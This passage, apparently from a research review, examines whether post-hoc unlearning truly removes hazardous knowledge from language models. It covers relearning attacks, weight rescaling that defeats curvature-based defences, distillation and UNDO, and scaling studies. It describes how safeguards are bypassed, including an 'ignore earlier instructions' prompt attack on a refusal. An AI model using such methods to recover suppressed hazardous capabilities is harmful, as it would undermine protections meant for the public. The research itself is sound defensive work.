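Rosati and colleagues found signs of this in real models. Several defended models that resisted ordinary fine-tuning sat in a region where the gradient was tiny and the loss hardly changed. Sophia, an optimiser that estimates curvature, brought the model unlearned by negative preference optimisation above 60% in 60 steps at its lowest learning rate. Muon, another optimiser that adjusts its steps to the geometry of the weights, failed to reach that level in 765 steps at any of three learning rates. Results on a gradient-difference model were similar. A tester using only Muon would have concluded that both defences held.

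They also rescaled the weights of the defended models, which left the outputs unchanged but made the loss steeper. The sharpness-aware model, which had resisted for the whole run at the same learning rate, now passed 60% accuracy in an average of 70 steps, and the RMU model did so in 23. TAR's result was less clear, since its average accuracy reached only 51% and at least one run broke the model. The same rescaling made the undefended model learn five times faster, so a higher learning rate would have produced part of the effect. Even so, the result suggests that much of the resistance came from the shape of the loss near the released weights and would not hold against someone who changes that shape.

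Relearning data need not be about the forbidden subject to bring back forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that sharing a format with that material did more to restore it than sharing a topic. A defence trained only against simulated relearning on the forbidden topic could easily miss this. The study did not test defences that simulate relearning, such as TAR, so the implication for them is an inference.

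That study also found that rewriting the forget questions in many different forms before unlearning consistently reduced this kind of recovery. The rewriting improved the trade-off between forgetting and retained ability, and it did not require simulating a learner. This suggests that some of the weakness comes from the narrow range of forget examples, which a better min-max objective would not fix by itself.

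The way recovery is measured can also hide the problem. In the same study, recovery often peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined, and an earlier benchmark had given some relearning sets more training steps than others. Giving every set the same number of training steps and checking every model at each step changed which data seemed most dangerous. Judging a simulated learner only at the end of its run may be similarly misleading.

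### A limit for one class of defences

All of this could be a record of methods that are still immature. Rosati and colleagues ask whether there is a limit that no better method could escape. They begin with how fast fine-tuning can proceed. On a bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within $\epsilon$ of the minimum once the number of steps reaches about

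$$\sqrt{\frac{2 L D^2}{\epsilon}}$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum and $L$ is the largest curvature. A defender who wants relearning to be slow can try to raise $D$ or $L$. (Traps such as $(0,0)$ in the two-weight model are a further possibility, but the paper sets them aside because they are rare in large networks and a noisy learner can escape them.)

The paper also dismisses raising $D$, arguing that pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks and that gradient ascent has failed to move them far enough. This argument restates Lee's premise about small changes. It is hasty, because removal in the oracle sense would presumably mean a large $D$, and the evidence against raising $D$ comes from older methods.

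The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss. The paper's own defence, SpecDef, does this by making some of the weight matrices stretch their inputs more in certain directions, by a large factor. It then inserts extra matrices that cancel the change, so the model's outputs stay the same. Scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point. But the loss becomes so sharply curved that ordinary learning rates are far too large. With a factor of 10,000 in five layers, fine-tuning destroyed the model's ability to produce text within 10 steps at all five learning rates. The curvature-aware optimisers also failed once the factor was high enough.

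SpecDef blocks relearning without removing any knowledge. The researchers applied it to a model whose earlier unlearning came undone in 20 to 33 steps at the four higher learning rates, and the knowledge remained in the model. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. The formula above limits how quickly a learner can succeed in the worst case, so a higher $L$ does not always slow real learning, and some models learned faster with small multipliers.

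Their theorem implies that anyone with the weights can always undo this kind of defence with fairly little extra computation. If the largest stretching factor in a network of $n$ layers is $M$, they can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers, because a product of $k$ mild matrices can replace one extreme matrix. If $M$ is a million, $k = 3$ brings it down to 100. The defender can raise $M$ as far as numerical precision allows, but the number of added layers needed to bring it down to a given level grows only with the logarithm of $M$. In a test with one defended layer, recovery from a factor of $10^5$ took one extra layer, and recovery from $10^9$ took three. In a small model with every layer defended, undoing the defence made the model four to ten times larger, and at the top of that range each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

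A companion theorem shows that, under standard assumptions about the data and the network, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while keeping the network's function the same. From the two results, the main text concludes that any method that maximises the time needed to learn something unsafe "is subject to this attack".

That sentence goes beyond what the theorems prove. Rosati and colleagues measured the stretching factors in models defended by TAR, RMU, representation noising and other methods, and found them almost the same as in the undefended model. These methods do not work by raising curvature, so the theorem does not apply to them. Rosati and colleagues therefore qualify the claim in an appendix, where they write that the framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class" and suggest that future methods could try to control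 how the weights line up with the relevant activations.

The failures of TAR and the sharpness-aware method show only how those methods performed under the tests so far, and the proven limit applies to a kind of defence that neither uses. A more general limit exists, but it has little practical use. If the set of learners in the min-max formula includes one with enough data and compute to teach the model the subject from scratch, no weights can keep the penalty low after that learner has finished. TAR's designers and Rosati's group both exclude such learners from their threat models.

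Removal requires a model to relearn at the oracle's pace, not to resist every learner. SpecDef makes a model relearn more slowly than an oracle while leaving the knowledge in its weights, and the theorem shows that a determined learner can undo the extra slowness. It does not show that an objective with a simulated learner must leave a model that relearns faster than the oracle. None of the tests of TAR or the sharpness-aware method described here included an oracle pretrained like the defended model, so none measured whether the defended model relearned faster than an oracle would.

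## Distillation and larger changes to the weights

All the objectives covered so far start from the reference model's weights, and the knowledge seems to come with those weights. In the oracle-copying experiment, the copy that started from random weights relearned the knowledge slowly. Lee and colleagues turned that control into a method that needs no oracle. The developer first suppresses the knowledge in the reference model with an ordinary unlearning method, then uses the unlearned model as a teacher and trains a student network, starting from random weights, to copy its outputs.

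### Why a fresh student does not inherit the knowledge

As in the oracle-copying experiment, the student's loss depends only on the gap between its predictions and the teacher's, not on the actual next token. Lee and colleagues kept all the Korean text in the distillation corpus, but the maximum-entropy teacher predicted a nearly even spread over the vocabulary for Korean text. The student learned to do the same and was never rewarded for predicting a Korean word.

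Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal helps to make this precise. Let $Y$ be a fact the reference model learned, $p_T$ the teacher's predictions and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the distillation text. If the text itself gives no clue to $Y$, the fact can reach the student's weights $\theta_S$ only through the teacher's predictions, so

$$I(\theta_S; Y) \le I\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x_1), \dots, p_T(\cdot \mid x_n);\, Y\big)$$

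The student can't inherit anything in the teacher's weights that doesn't affect these predictions. The inequality fails for a student that starts from the reference model's weights, because those weights already depend on $Y$. It also doesn't strictly apply to the Korean experiment, where the distillation text was full of Korean. The student's slow relearning there depends on the loss not rewarding it for using that Korean text.

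The right-hand side of the inequality is zero only if the teacher's predictions are clean, and those predictions can include a forbidden fact even when the text is harmless. Addie Foote, a co-author of the paper, gave an example in an online discussion with other researchers. Suppose a model has learned that a company has data centres in two places, one of them secret. A developer deletes every sentence about the secret site but keeps "The company's data centre is in", followed by the public location. A teacher that has not unlearned the secret might give each place a probability of 45%, and a student trained to match those probabilities learns both. In a preliminary experiment on simple stories, Foote's team filtered the forget material out of the distillation text, but the student still did well on that material. The same filtering worked for English and Korean, which appear in very different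 contexts. Foote concluded that changing the teacher's predictions is more effective than changing the text.

A less obvious kind of leak is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from outputs that seem to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues explained it by a shared starting point. Suppose the teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + v$, where $v$ is a small change, and the student starts at $\theta_0$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jv$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared gap moves the student by

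$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta \lVert J v \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the text is about. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the derivatives differ and this guarantee no longer holds. In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Lee uses this result to explain why freshly initialised students don't acquire the knowledge the teacher was meant to unlearn, and writes that transmission fails when the initialisations differ.

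Evidence from 2026 is divided on whether subliminal learning depends on a shared initialisation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that the effect appears mainly when teacher and student share one. It explains the effect as the student learning a steering vector, a fixed direction added to its activations that shifts its behaviour. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differ in initial weights, pretraining corpora, and even size and architecture. In one set-up, the teachers acquired preferences by fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and the students trained on the teachers' next-token probabilities.

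A shared starting point therefore can't be the whole explanation for clean students. The inequality doesn't depend on one, and it allows leaks of this kind because it limits the student only to what the teacher's predictions reveal. There are two reasons to expect less leakage after unlearning, though. The teachers in the 2026 study had preferences that nobody had suppressed, and its students were already pretrained, so they may have had concepts for a preference to attach to, which a random network lacks. It is still unknown whether traces of suppressed knowledge can pass to a fresh student in this way, and a relearning test on the student is the most direct way to find out.

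### Three unlearned teachers

Lee and colleagues ran that test with three kinds of teacher, made with gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU. The students started from random weights and trained for as many steps as pretraining had taken. The unlearning beforehand had taken far fewer steps. In the language setting, it took 100 steps for gradient difference and maximum entropy, and 500 for RMU.

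The teachers varied in quality. The table shows results for one of the eight learning rates that the team tried for each method in each setting. For RMU, this is the lowest rate, which did the least damage to retained abilities. Lower loss on English is better, and higher loss on Korean means more forgetting.

| Teacher | English loss | Korean loss | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
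|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.94 | 3.47 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Gradient difference | 5.08 | 35.13 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 4.99 | 12.38 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| RMU | 5.46 | 7.27 | 75.8% | 22.8% |

A model that guessed evenly among the 256,000 tokens in the Gemma vocabulary would have a loss of 12.45. The maximum-entropy objective trains the teacher to guess this way on Korean, and the teacher's loss almost exactly matched that value. Gradient difference produced a model that gave the correct Korean token far less probability than uniform guessing would.

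Distillation made the unlearning more robust. The students kept the teachers' behaviour but mostly did not inherit the knowledge that fine-tuning could quickly revive in the teachers. The exception was RMU in arithmetic, where Foote reports that the distilled model was less robust than the other two. The team did not test why, but the table suggests that the RMU teacher still gave some correct answers and passed some of them on, which the inequality allows. Even at its gentlest setting, RMU reduced retained ability more than the other methods did, and the model still answered nearly a quarter of the multiplication and division problems correctly. Lowering that to 3.5% also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction to 52%.

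The relearning test was the same severe one used in the oracle-copying experiment, and even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% on the forgotten operations.

The drawback is that distillation took about as much compute as training on filtered data. This surprised several people in the discussion, one of whom had expected about a tenth as much. Foote was also surprised and suggested two possible reasons. The team had not softened the teacher's probabilities, though doing so can speed up distillation, and the original models were undertrained, so pretraining was unusually short.

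### UNDO

To spend less, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model's weights without replacing them entirely. They call the method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The first step is ordinary unlearning, for which they chose maximum entropy. They then copy the unlearned model and corrupt every weight in the copy:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta\, N$$

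Here $N$ is a set of random values like those normally used to initialise a network. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which erases it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. In the last step, the corrupted copy is trained to match the outputs of the teacher, which is the unlearned model before corruption. Training stops when the copy regains 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or after one pass through the pretraining corpus, whichever comes first.

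With the team's usual $\beta$ of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.6, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random value. Most of the corruption is therefore shrinkage. This can still do a lot of damage because attention, the part of the network that sets how much each earlier token counts, multiplies the outputs of two weight matrices. If both matrices shrink to 40% of their size, the attention scores fall to 16%, and the model weights the tokens almost equally.

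The team's sweep over $\alpha$ and $\beta$ supports this reading. Raising $\alpha$ consistently made relearning slower and repair longer, while $\beta$ mattered much less. Full-sized noise helped at an $\alpha$ of 0.1, but for most larger values of $\alpha$ in the language setting, noise at a twentieth to a half of full size worked at least as well.

Lee and colleagues measure robustness by how far UNDO closes the gap between unlearning alone and filtered retraining:

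$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where $P$ is performance on the forget material after relearning. If relearning takes the unlearned model to 80%, the filtered model to 50% and the UNDO model to 65%, then $R$ is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the UNDO model is as slow to relearn as the oracle, which is removal in the sense used here.

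Robustness rose roughly linearly with compute in the language setting, while in arithmetic it rose more steeply at first. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean, but the arithmetic model needed at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At 0.6, repair used about 35% of the pretraining corpus in the language setting and 20% in arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues' main claim is that UNDO at full strength is as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while taking 60–80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The claim concerns the two synthetic tasks, on models of 100 and 300 million weights.

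The compute figure probably makes UNDO look more efficient than it is. The team counts training steps, but each distillation step also has to run the teacher. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the compute for each step. By that estimate, 60–80% of the steps would be about 80–107% of the compute. Some of the saving may also come from the stopping rule, which accepts a model up to 5% worse than its teacher on retained material. But a developer with a more efficient way to distil could use less compute, and Foote said she would treat the percentages as a comparison between noise levels, not as precise figures.

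The labelling figure needs a similar adjustment. Perfect filtering requires a correct label for every document, but Fabien Roger, who had worked with Deeb on the held-out-facts test, pointed out in the discussion that a developer would normally label a small sample and train a classifier to sort the rest. Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with perfect filtering, so their result doesn't show how UNDO would compare with filtering by a classifier trained on the same 0.01%.

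### Comparison with cheaper defences

The team also compared UNDO with sharpness-aware unlearning, which flattens the loss around the unlearned weights, and with representation noising, which makes activations on forget text look like random noise. They built both on maximum entropy and tuned each over eight settings. A third method, UNDIAL, unlearns by distillation but doesn't damage the weights first.

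Before relearning, gradient difference and plain maximum entropy balanced forgetting and retention well, but both deteriorated quickly under attack. Sharpness-aware unlearning and representation noising were designed to prevent this, but they also lost much of their effect as relearning increased to 40 and then 500 steps. UNDO, with $\alpha = 0.6$, held up at every attack strength tested and came close to filtered retraining.

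The comparison doesn't use equal compute, since UNDO's repair used a fifth to a third of the pretraining corpus, while the plain unlearning methods ran for 100 steps or fewer in these settings. A fairer reading is that none of the low-compute methods the team tried could do what UNDO did with much more training. Lee's argument predicts this, but the result doesn't show how the other methods would have performed with as much compute as UNDO.

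### UNDO on Gemma

A harder test used Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight Google model with about two billion weights, and the hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied maximum entropy or RMU unlearning to the model, then UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$. Setting $\beta$ to 0 adds no noise, so the second step only shrank every weight by a quarter.

They attacked the resulting models with seven relearning set-ups, varying the data, its format and the learning rate, and reported the most successful attack on each method. Some attacks shrank the weights by 5% before fine-tuning. Representation noising was much more vulnerable to these attacks, though it resisted others better. This fits other groups' evidence that some defences depend on the exact values of the released weights.

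UNDO improved on its own teacher in every configuration, for both biology and cyber questions. But the UNDO models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and the other methods reached a similar trade-off between resisting relearning and keeping general ability. UNDO was among the best options for biology but only competitive for cyber, without the clear lead it had on the synthetic tasks.

Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation. They had no access to Gemma's original corpus and trained on 300 million tokens of substitute text, which is 0.015% of the two trillion tokens that Google used. This also explains the mild $\alpha$. After the same sort of repair, the model's MMLU accuracy was as follows:

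| $\alpha$ | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (untouched model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last score is no better than guessing. In the synthetic settings, a model damaged at 0.6 recovered after training on 20–35% of its pretraining corpus. If Gemma needed even 20%, it would take 400 billion tokens, more than 1,300 times what the team used.

The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a developer with the original data and a large budget would reproduce the synthetic results. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published that test or any replication of UNDO on a larger model, so the evidence that distillation can match filtered retraining still comes from networks with a few hundred million weights. The forgotten material in those networks was also unusually broad. Korean and multiplication each account for a large share of what they learned, whereas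 Gemma's hazardous knowledge is narrow and mixed in with the rest of biology and computing.

### How far the weights have to move

UNDO works by moving the weights far from their pretrained values, and Siddiqui and colleagues had reason to think that this movement was what mattered. To compare their unlearned image classifiers, they measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, $\lVert \theta_u - \theta_{\text{ref}} \rVert$. They also checked whether accuracy collapsed somewhere along the straight line between them, as it did between the original model and the oracle.

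Both measures predicted which models would regain the forgotten pictures, but distance was more reliable. The older methods that best resisted this penalised large weights while fine-tuning on the retained photographs, which moved the weights further. Without this penalty, the same fine-tuning did not unlearn the forget set at all.

They then built three methods to exploit this. Weight distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and retrains the model on the retained photographs. It resembles UNDO without a teacher, and it never looks at the forget set. The second method makes distance part of the objective:

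$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}} \rVert$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss rewards distance. The third, connectivity-based fine-tuning, raises the loss at the midpoint between the original weights and the current ones, so that the two end up on opposite sides of a barrier.

The first two were far more resistant to relearning than earlier methods. The third produced the highest barrier but resisted relearning less, and its weights had not moved very far. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect this is because it acts on the outputs at the midpoint and changes the weights only indirectly. The distance and midpoint objectives also made other unlearning methods more robust when applied as a second stage. TAR, which trains against simulated relearning, added no resistance when used the same way.

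These results all came from ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, image classifiers with about 11 and 21 million weights. The models had to forget a few hundred unusual photographs, which is quite different from forgetting a capability. The retain set contained every other photograph in the training data, and no language model developer has a retain set that complete.

Distance from the original weights transfers poorly to language models as a predictor of resistance. Chen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two in unlearned Llama models, and it went from −0.36 to −0.10 when they left out the models made by their own method. For the larger Llama, with three billion weights, the correlation changed sign. This is because random damage moves a language model's weights a long way and can just break the model.

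Their own method, forget-retain pruning, damages the model selectively. It ranks weights by how much more active their inputs are on forget text than on retain text, favoring large weights, and sets the top-ranked ones to zero. It needs only a few passes over sample text, so it is close to the targeted damage that several people in the discussion of UNDO had hoped for. Roger guessed that better-targeted noise might give near-perfect robustness for 1% of pretraining compute. Lee thought this would depend on how broad the capability is and how widely it is spread through the network, and he expected single facts to be the easiest case.

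Chen and colleagues tested pruning on facts about invented authors. They scored each model by extraction strength, which is higher when a shorter prompt is enough to make it complete an answer. After fine-tuning on a mixture of forget and retain examples, the results for the one-billion-weight Llama were:

| Model | Extraction strength, unlearned | After relearning | General ability, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
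| Oracle | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.441 | 0.498 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

Pruning came much closer to the oracle than the two older methods and took almost no compute, but the pruned model recovered by 0.102, compared with 0.007 for the oracle. The model had also learned these facts through fine-tuning, and earlier experiments found such knowledge easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. On pretrained knowledge, in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, a version of pruning lowered accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retain data did not restore it. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 78.8% to 66.8%. The attack used no forget data, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist an attacker who has some.

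*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* repeatedly blends random initial values into the weights during unlearning, an approach between changing the weights once by a large amount and permanently removing selected parts of them. If each round replaces 10% of a weight, and we ignore the training between rounds, 35% of the original value is left after ten rounds and about 0.5% after fifty, by which point the method has become a form of retraining.

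### Whether distillation still counts as post-hoc

Distilling a model into a randomly initialized student only partly counts as post-hoc unlearning, which is supposed to avoid retraining from scratch. The developer can decide what to remove after pretraining, but the student keeps none of the original weights and trains for as long as a new model would. The method is closer to retraining on the teacher's predictions instead of raw text.

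Some methods described as "distillation" are much smaller interventions. *DUET* (2026) starts with a model that refuses certain questions because of an instruction at the start of its prompt, and trains that refusal into the model's weights. In a test on 500 questions about Harry Potter, adding a prompt that told the model to ignore earlier instructions sharply weakened the prompted version, while the trained version held up better. The test did not measure resistance to relearning. Because DUET starts from the original weights, the oracle-copying result gives no reason to expect the knowledge to be gone.

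Roger argued that distillation into fresh weights is hardly different from filtering. He said an RMU model produces noise when text looks harmful and behaves normally otherwise, so it is in effect a classifier, and distilling it amounts to skipping the text it flags. Foote replied that filtering depends only on the text, while the teacher's predictions can leak forbidden knowledge even on text that looks harmless. She expected unlearning to change those predictions in small ways that matter. Roger was about 60% confident in his view for RMU, and neither had run the experiment. Foote is right that a teacher that still shows the knowledge can leak it, but that doesn't make distillation better than training a new model on the filtered text itself, which involves no teacher.

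Distillation does let a developer decide later what to remove. Lee argued that harmful abilities can come from unexpected combinations of harmless knowledge, which a filter has to anticipate but unlearning can address once someone has seen the behaviour. A developer could adjust the unlearning until the behaviour looked right and only then distill the model. Roger doubted that behaviour would be a good guide, because an unlearned model can stop helping with a dangerous task and still make informative predictions on the relevant pretraining text. He did come to see a use for UNDO as a trial run, at about 10% of the compute, before a full distillation. He found it "brutally expensive" as a method in its own right, at around 30% of the compute of retraining for a robustness of 50%.

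These experiments mostly support Lee's side on how much compute removal needs. Relearning slowed to the oracle's pace only when most of the original weights were gone, and in the language setting compute rose roughly in proportion to the robustness gained. A method that reached an $R$ near 1 with a few per cent of pretraining compute, on pretrained knowledge and without breaking the model, would refute the claim that removal has to take a lot of compute. The selective pruning results suggest that some of the compute used for indiscriminate damage is wasted, though the method is still some way from matching the oracle.

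If a developer already plans to distil a large model, the only extra work is unlearning that model first. Companies routinely train small models to copy large ones because small models are cheaper to run. If the synthetic results carry over, the small model could be published without the knowledge. The large model would still have the knowledge after unlearning, so it would have to stay private. A developer who wants to publish the large model itself would have to retrain it or use something like UNDO at a low $\alpha$, a setting that showed no clear advantage in the Gemma test over methods that need less compute.

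## How model size affects the outcome

The best evidence that distillation can remove knowledge comes from models with a few hundred million weights. Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about a trillion. If unlearning works differently at different sizes, results from small models may be weak evidence about the models that people worry about. Larger size could plausibly make removal either easier or harder.

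### Two expectations

Unlearning may suppress knowledge less deeply in larger models. A larger model has more weights available for each fact, so it may store the fact redundantly, and an unlearning run that blocks one route to it may leave others open. Developers also train larger models on more text, usually in proportion to their size, so an unlearning run of fixed length is shorter relative to the original training. *Language Models Resist Alignment*, a 2024 paper, reported a related effect for fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuned models tended to revert towards their pretraining behaviour when trained further, and this tendency was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining. How fast it grows with model size remained an open question.

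Larger models may separate topics more cleanly, which would make it easier to remove one without harming the rest. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.047 for activations of 448 numbers and 0.022 for activations of 2,048. If subjects were laid out like random directions, going from the narrower network to the wider one would roughly halve the overlap between them. Wybitul and colleagues found that less overlap means less collateral damage, though they tested only one size of model. This arithmetic doesn't show that larger models actually have less overlap, since they also represent more things and may use the extra dimensions for those.

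Both guesses could be right, because the first is mainly about how easily knowledge comes back and the second mainly about how much else unlearning damages. After unlearning, a large model might fail every test on a subject, show few side effects, and still relearn the subject in a few steps.

### Filtering and unlearning from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights

Rathi and Radford (2026) provide the most direct test in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and tried to keep them from learning medicine while preserving related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because models this small know too little about weapons to measure.

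They compared two kinds of pretraining data filtering. Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels as medical. Token filtering acts on individual words and phrases, and they tried two forms of it. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is never trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Filtering individual tokens makes sense because medical passages are spread across the web. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the documents classified as medical were not medical.

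To label tokens, they used a tool that breaks the activations of an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, into thousands of describable features. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated several medical features, then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels to sort the whole corpus.

Loss on medical text is hard to compare between sizes, so they converted it into compute. For each filtered model, they asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. Suppose the loss falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-\alpha}$ without filtering and as $C^{-\alpha'}$ with it. The slowdown, which is the filtered model's compute divided by the unfiltered model's, then grows as

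$$S(C) \propto C^{\,1 - \alpha'/\alpha}$$

Rathi and Radford found that $\alpha'$ was smaller than $\alpha$, so filtering became more effective as models grew. Equal exponents would give the same slowdown at every model size, whereas if $\alpha'$ were half of $\alpha$, for example, a hundred times more compute would multiply the slowdown by ten.

At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. The models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so compute rises with the square of model size. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million weights would, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million. The smallest model in the series has more than 22 million weights, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the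 unfiltered trend to smaller sizes, and it is safer to treat it as an order of magnitude.

Filtering directly raises the models' loss on medical text, so they also tested the largest models on questions. All the filtered versions scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, with no noticeable drop on subjects outside biology and medicine. On common health questions, models trained with token filtering were at least ten times less likely to answer correctly than the unfiltered model, and one of them attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

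Some drawbacks of filtering also shrank with size. Small models trained with token filtering were worse than unfiltered ones at telling medical text from other text, which could make it hard to train them to refuse medical questions, but the gap closed as the models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, refusal training made the token-removal model decline health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without making it refuse ordinary requests. Labelling errors sharply weakened filtering, but in a large enough model, a poor classifier set to remove text aggressively could still come close to a good one, though the model lost some general ability.

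### How fast RMU came undone

Rathi and Radford also ran a relearning test, in which they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until its loss matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached this loss fastest. They compared the filtered models to models given 1,000 steps of RMU, using PubMed papers as the forget set.

At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed 1.5 times fewer tokens to relearn the medical knowledge than the document-filtered model, 3 times fewer than the one trained with loss masking and 13 times fewer than the one trained with token removal. Before retraining, it had the highest loss on medical text of the four, about 10.7. That was three times the loss of the token-removal model and close to the 11.5 expected from random guessing over its vocabulary, but most of the difference disappeared within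 a couple of training steps. The token-removal model is the closest comparison here to a model that never learned the material, though its training text had gaps where tokens were removed. Compared with that model, RMU only suppressed the knowledge.

As size increased, every model needed a smaller share of its pretraining compute to catch up, and the share fell fastest for RMU. A falling share proves little by itself, because pretraining compute grows so quickly with size. A model with 30 times the weights trains on 30 times as many tokens, so if relearning took the same number of tokens at both sizes, it would take a 30 times smaller share of the larger model's pretraining tokens. But this doesn't explain the widening gap between RMU and filtering, because both are measured against the same pretraining compute at any given size.

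The gap could widen because RMU's suppression gets shallower in larger models, or because larger filtered models have more to learn, since filtering left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and only the first would support the pessimistic guess.

### A study with no trend

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a paper mainly about suppressing knowledge during pretraining, used the same corpus and unwanted subject and got what looks like the opposite result. In its tests, an RMU model needed 1.34, 1.43, 1.40 and 1.47 times as many tokens to relearn the subject as a document-filtered model, at 113 million, 224 million, 521 million and 1.03 billion weights respectively. RMU's advantage over filtering hardly changed with size, whereas in the other study RMU did worse than filtering and the gap grew with size.

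Most of the conflict between the two studies comes from applying RMU to different models. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to the filtered model, so their ratios measure what unlearning adds to filtering. Rathi and Radford don't name their starting model, but they present RMU as an alternative to filtering, and their result makes sense only if they started from the unfiltered model, because RMU would be unlikely to make a filtered model relearn faster. RMU therefore had a whole subject to suppress in their study, but very little in Glarou and Jaggi's.

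The steady ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks. At every model size, RMU increased resistance by about 40,000 to 50,000 tokens of fine-tuning. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so RMU added about one step, which is too small a difference to show much about scaling, even averaged over three runs.

Tuning may account for some of the trend that Rathi and Radford saw. They report one target scale for RMU ($c = 20$) and one retain weight (100) for all their models. Glarou and Jaggi point out that typical activation size differs between models, so the same $c$ is a different intervention in each. They set $c$ relative to the activations and searched for the best retain weight at each size, which fell from 125 in their smallest model to 1 in their largest. If the best settings shift that much, fixed ones could make RMU look progressively worse for reasons unrelated to how larger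 models store knowledge. Testing this would require retuning RMU at each size on unfiltered models, and nobody appears to have published that experiment.

### Frequent facts

If larger models store facts more redundantly, the facts that appear most often in their training data should be the hardest to unlearn. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested this in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* by training four models with 20 to 210 million weights on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, reworded each time. After also training on questions and answers about half of the people, the models could answer questions about the rest.

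The team then unlearned the answers to questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer. They tested the model by asking the questions again and by giving it the start of a biography to complete. In the 20-million-weight model, gradient ascent pushed question-answering scores below 20% for both frequent and rare people, but in biography completion the model kept about 20 percentage points more of its score on the frequent people than on the rare ones. Training the model to answer "I don't know" was the shallowest method, with biography completion scores never falling below 98%.

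The frequency effect held at all four sizes. The gap between the two checks widened as the models grew, with larger models losing the answers to the questions but keeping more of the same facts in biographies. Testing with questions alone would have missed these remaining facts, and would have missed more of them in the largest model than in the smallest.

Krishnan and colleagues take this as a sign that complete erasure gets harder with size. That is plausible and fits the pessimistic guess, but a slightly adapted version of the optimistic guess would also explain it. The forget set contained only questions, and a larger model might separate answering questions from completing text more cleanly. Training could then satisfy the loss by changing only how the model answers questions. So although separation between subjects helps unlearning, separation between two ways of expressing the same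 fact would hurt it. If that is what happened, a forget set with the facts in many formats should narrow the gap, much as rewriting the forget questions reduced recovery in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*.

The set-up may also exaggerate redundancy. All four models trained on the same biographies for 100 passes, so the larger ones had far more weights per fact. In ordinary pretraining, the corpus grows with the model. This introduces a different problem, because most facts appear about ten times as often in a corpus ten times as large. If frequency makes facts harder to unlearn, that alone should make unlearning harder in larger models, however they store facts.

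The team also saw the frequency effect in OLMo-7B, a real model whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared together in the corpus, then unlearned either common pairs or pairs at least 100 times rarer. Unlearning worked faster on the rare pairs for the same loss of other abilities. Even when the model stopped naming the common capitals, it still scored above 99% at judging whether a stated capital was correct. OLMo-7B was the only model of its size they tested, so the result confirms the frequency effect but adds no evidence about the trend with size.

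### Studies that look only at outputs

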